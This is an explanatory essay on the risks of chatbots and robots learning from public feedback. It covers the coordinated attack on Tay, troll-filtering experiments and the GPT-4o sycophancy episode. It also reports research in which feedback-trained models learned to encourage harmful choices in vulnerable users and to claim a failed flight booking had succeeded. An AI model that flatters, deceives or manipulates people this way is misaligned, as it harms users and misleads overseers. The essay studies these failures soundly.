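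## Chatbots that learned from the public

If a robot stores what people tell it, a stranger's remark can change its later trips. Chatbots have learned from strangers on a large scale for years, and their makers have published a good deal about what went wrong. Feedback to a chatbot mostly arrives as text or clicks, so there are no facial expressions to misread. It often comes from an account the company can recognise, but the company still has to decide whose feedback to believe.

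### Tay's first day

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. It also had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Within 24 hours, Tay was tweeting offensive words and images after what Microsoft called "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft took Tay offline and accepted responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

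Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting users and later making offensive remarks of its own, so some of its offensive output may have been repetition rather than learning.

Fickinger and colleagues point out that Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, most users wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment. The pranksters could get it by sending extremely racist messages or by sending a very large number of messages.

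Extreme messages and frequent messages need different remedies. Suppose a bot sets its rudeness to the average rudeness of the messages it receives, and 95 ordinary users send 10 messages each with a rudeness of 0. Five pranksters can raise the average to 0.5 by sending 10 messages each with a rudeness of 10, or by sending 190 messages each with a rudeness of 1. Capping every message at 1 cuts the effect of the first attack to 0.05, and giving every user equal weight does the same for the second, but neither remedy reduces the effect of the other attack. Equal weight also fails if one prankster opens a hundred accounts.

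### Telling helpers from trolls

A more ambitious remedy is to work out who the pranksters are and ignore them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test called SafetyMix to compare ways of doing this. A program must learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, such as insults, using 200 examples. Each simulated user supplies about ten labeled messages. Helpers label theirs correctly, while the standard troll gives the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

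The researchers then tested the program on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, weighting safe and unsafe ones so that guessing would be wrong half the time. The error rate was 4 percent when all the users were helpers, and 31 percent when half were trolls and the program treated everyone's input as correct.

Filtering by example checks each label separately. The software divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and compares the model's predictions with the labels in the part it left out. If a label differs from the prediction, the software removes the example or flips the label. Filtering by user counts how often each person's labels differ from the model's predictions and discards everything from anyone who exceeds a threshold.

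Ju and colleagues also tested a method that scores each example x by combining the two kinds of evidence:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the same user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over that user's other examples, and α sets how much the example itself counts. The software removes examples with low scores.

Suppose two users each mark a borderline joke as safe, and the model puts the probability that it is safe at 0.4. The first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second's average 0.2. With α = 0.5, the first user's label scores 0.65 and the second's scores 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first and removes the second. A filter that used only the model's probability of 0.4 for the joke would have removed both.

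The table shows the error rates. "Gaslight trolls" supply only harmful text that is hard to recognise, and mark all of it safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Half standard trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Flip suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Blend labels with the model's predictions | 4% | 24% | 21% |
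| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users and examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, the best filter removed the most suspicious users and then checked everyone else's examples one by one. Filters that only removed users did much worse, partly because even a troll labels some messages correctly and the program had few examples to spare. Most filters also made the program slightly worse when there were no trolls, because they removed some of the helpers' examples.

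None of the methods helped against gaslight trolls. Every filter that removed examples or flipped labels had an error rate between 28 and 38 percent, compared with 21 percent for no filter. Blending the labels with the model's predictions performed the same as no filter. When the software checked examples one by one, it found only 12 percent of the wrong labels, and only 29 percent of the examples it flagged were mislabelled.

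Better detection may not be enough either. The filter that removed whole users found 63 percent of the trolls' examples without removing any from helpers, yet it had the highest error rate. This is hard to explain, since removing every wrong label would have lowered the rate to 5 percent. Ju and colleagues suspect one reason is that nobody in this test labels the difficult kind of harmful text correctly.

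People could do the same to a robot. If a group of friends lured it into crowding strangers and cheered each time it did, every example they gave it would be bad behaviour labelled as good. If the strangers hurried away without reacting, the robot would have no correctly labelled examples of crowding to compare with the cheers.

### Feedback from BlenderBot 3's users

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Paid workers judged 527 of the users' messages. Judging each message alongside the user's other messages identified poor messages better than judging each one separately. This supports the idea that trolls tend to send more than one poor message. But the users had not labelled anything, so the test could not show whether the filter would help a chatbot learn.

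A follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), tested that by training a model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the public to predict whether a reply is good. The model was right 80.7 percent of the time. Filtering out users who often disagreed with its predictions raised this only to 82.0 percent. A model trained on just 22,928 judgments by paid workers reached 88.8 percent, and adding the filtered clicks raised that to 89.2 percent. Paid workers also supplied the correct answers for the test, which probably favoured the model trained on paid workers' judgments.

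Trolls may not have been the main source of noise. About 30 percent of participants tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages, but much of their feedback seemed genuine. In those conversations, the paid workers approved of 80.9 percent of the replies that users had liked, compared with 76.6 percent of those that drew no feedback. Sincere people also disagreed a great deal. When users marked a reply as nonsensical, the paid workers thought it was good about half the time.

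Learning from the public did eventually help. Xu and colleagues trained a new version on paid judgments, public clicks and existing safety data, and the share of good replies rose from 85.3 to 94.4 percent. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the chatbot is trained in large batches, not during conversations, which gave the researchers time to check the data first. A robot company could also train in batches and check the data, so that a prank does not quickly change the whole fleet.

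### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a teacher

Someone who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as someone who always gives the right one, as long as you know which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this idea to train simulated robots. Teachers watch two clips of a robot and choose the better one. The method models the probability that teacher k prefers clip A to clip B as

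P(A over B) = σ(αₖ × (R(A) − R(B)))

R is the reward function that the robot is learning, σ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1, and αₖ is the trust given to teacher k. If A is really better by 2 points, a teacher with a trust of 1 chooses it 88 percent of the time, one with a trust of 0 chooses at random, and one with a trust of −1 chooses it only 12 percent of the time. The software learns the rewards and every teacher's trust together. When a teacher's trust becomes negative, the software treats each of that teacher's choices as evidence for the other option.

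But the same choices always have a second explanation, because reversing the sign of every reward and every teacher's trust leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether most teachers are honest and a few are lying, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting with equal trust in every teacher and no opinion about the rewards, so that the majority determines which explanation is chosen.

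In tests with three reliable teachers and one adversary, who tended to choose the worse clip, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable teacher and three adversaries, it never did. With ten teachers, it succeeded about 99 percent of the time whenever reliable ones outnumbered adversaries. In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, it reached a success rate of about 85 percent when one teacher in four was an adversary. The best of three competing methods reached about half that rate, though none of the three could reverse a teacher's choices.

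All of these teachers were simulated, and each kept the same identity throughout. When the adversary switched at random between teaching reliably and opposing the others, the method still found the right direction, but it mostly ignored that teacher's choices instead of reversing them.

The method also assumes that everyone is judging by the same goal, which makes it dangerous to use on a pavement. Suppose nine pedestrians like a robot to pass quickly, and a wheelchair user always prefers it to wait. Her choices oppose the majority's as consistently as a troll's would, so the software could give her negative trust. It would then count each of her objections to being squeezed as support for squeezing, whereas an ordinary filter would at worst ignore her. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's choices could override a legitimate minority view.

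### An update that users liked

A perfect troll filter would not have prevented OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

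OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to sycophancy in its chatbot, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say how much of the problem came from the clicks alone.

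Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

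Flattery can win approval from people who are answering honestly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality than those of a model that did not flatter them, and trusted the sycophantic model more. A filter that removes feedback from people who disagree with everyone else would keep these ratings, because the participants largely agreed.

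Negative feedback can mislead in the same way. *WildReward* (2026), a project on learning from real chatbot conversations, found that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. A robot that refuses to give a stranger someone else's dinner is likely to get the same reaction.

### Thanks for a job not done

People can also approve of a failure because they are polite or don't know that it happened. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that worked with simulated users by day and learned from their reactions each night. In a simulated shop, one model failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The software that interpreted users' responses gave this reaction its top score, so the model learned from its failure as if it had succeeded.

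A single early mistake like this could ruin a model's performance. Kongsilp followed 20 models that learned from such readings. Seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended up scoring 3 or less out of 100, mainly because they had stopped buying anything.

A second experiment put the models in customer service, where users could see the conversation but not the company's database. Users often thanked the model sincerely after it had made the wrong change or none at all. The software identified their thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the conversations it selected for training were failures. After training on them, the larger of the two models completed 4 percent of test tasks, down from 23 percent. Training only on real successes also lowered its completion rate, to 13 percent, so the misleading thanks may explain only part of the drop.

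A delivery robot's customer is in the same position. She opens the lid, finds her dinner warm and gives five stars, without knowing that the robot forced a wheelchair user to back up along the pavement. Measuring her satisfaction more accurately would not reveal this. Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only if the user could check the result. By that rule, the company can use her rating to learn about the temperature of the food, but not about how the robot treated people on the way.

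### Two users in a hundred

A system that learns to maximise approval can learn which users to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Each user's background information contained clues to which group they belonged to.

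Even when only 2 percent of users were easily influenced in this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the information about the easily influenced users did not describe them as gullible.

A calculation shows why so few people can be enough. Suppose sensible advice pleases 70 percent of ordinary users and 50 percent of easily influenced users, while encouragement pleases 20 percent of ordinary users and all of the easily influenced ones.

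| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.6% |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 69.6% |
| Encourages only the easily influenced 2% | 70.6% |

The last policy gains only one percentage point, but it has the highest score, so training will favour it if the model can tell the users apart. On the company's charts, it would look like a slight improvement. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no easily influenced users.

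Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem, and that mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop it. Using another model to discard harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others. For example, one chatbot had learned to claim it had booked a flight when the booking had failed. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

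The experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending harm, and that an average over all users can hide the manipulation. They do not measure how often this happens with real people, because language models played all the users and the researchers designed the situations to reward manipulation.

### A robot that prefers the easily pleased

Unlike these chatbots, a street robot trained on smiles could partly choose whom it meets. Suppose 40 percent of people smile at it on a street full of tourists and 5 percent do on a street full of commuters. If it makes half its trips on each street, 22.5 percent of the people it meets will smile. If it makes three quarters of its trips among the tourists, about 31 percent will, although it treats nobody any better. A company could prevent this by choosing routes without regard to reactions, and by comparing smiles only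 with those on the same street at the same time of day.

That would not stop the robot from treating people on the same street differently. It might learn to perform for families with phones out and squeeze past people who never react. This is an inference from the chatbot experiments. The robot would not need to know anyone's name. The chatbots also relied on clues about what kind of person they were dealing with, and a robot's camera can see many such clues, including age, clothing and a wheelchair.

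### One frown is too little to judge a person by

Filtering out trolls, by contrast, depends on recognising individuals. Ju and colleagues had about ten examples from each user, but a passer-by may give a robot only one or two reactions.

Suppose 5 percent of the people who react to a robot are trolls. Their reactions look wrong to its software 80 percent of the time, and sincere people's look wrong 20 percent of the time, because faces are hard to read and people disagree. The probability that someone is a troll is then:

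| Reactions from one person | Probability of a troll |
|---|---|
| One, which looks wrong | 17% |
| Two, which both look wrong | 46% |
| Ten, of which eight look wrong | 99.5% |

If 100 people each gave one reaction, removing everyone whose reaction looks wrong would discard 4 trolls and 19 sincere people. Some of the 19 would have unusual needs, such as the wheelchair user.

Chatbot developers can choose which users to learn from based on their conversation history. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to learn from real conversations that includes only users with 3 to 100 conversations, since users with more are often automated. For a robot on a pavement, the minimum would exclude most people, and the maximum could exclude a shopkeeper who sees the robot every day and has more reason than most to complain about it.

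To keep a record of someone, a robot would have to recognise them when it met them again, probably by their face, which privacy law restricts. A company that obeys the law may be unable to identify a persistent troll, while its robots could still learn to exploit certain types of people. The company could cap how many reactions count from one corner in ten minutes, which requires no recognition, but the cap would also undercount a real protest by twenty people who cannot get past.

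Learning from people on the street has one advantage over learning from Twitter users, because a prankster has to turn up in person and cannot open a hundred accounts. Even so, paying people to judge the robots looks more promising than filtering the public's reactions. BlenderBot 3 learned more from paid judgments than from four times as many public clicks. Paid testers can also agree to be recognised, and each can meet the robots often enough to build up a record.

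Testers would have to look like anyone else on the street. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to manipulate than users because the model usually has no information about them. If testers wore company vests, a robot could learn to give way only to people wearing them.
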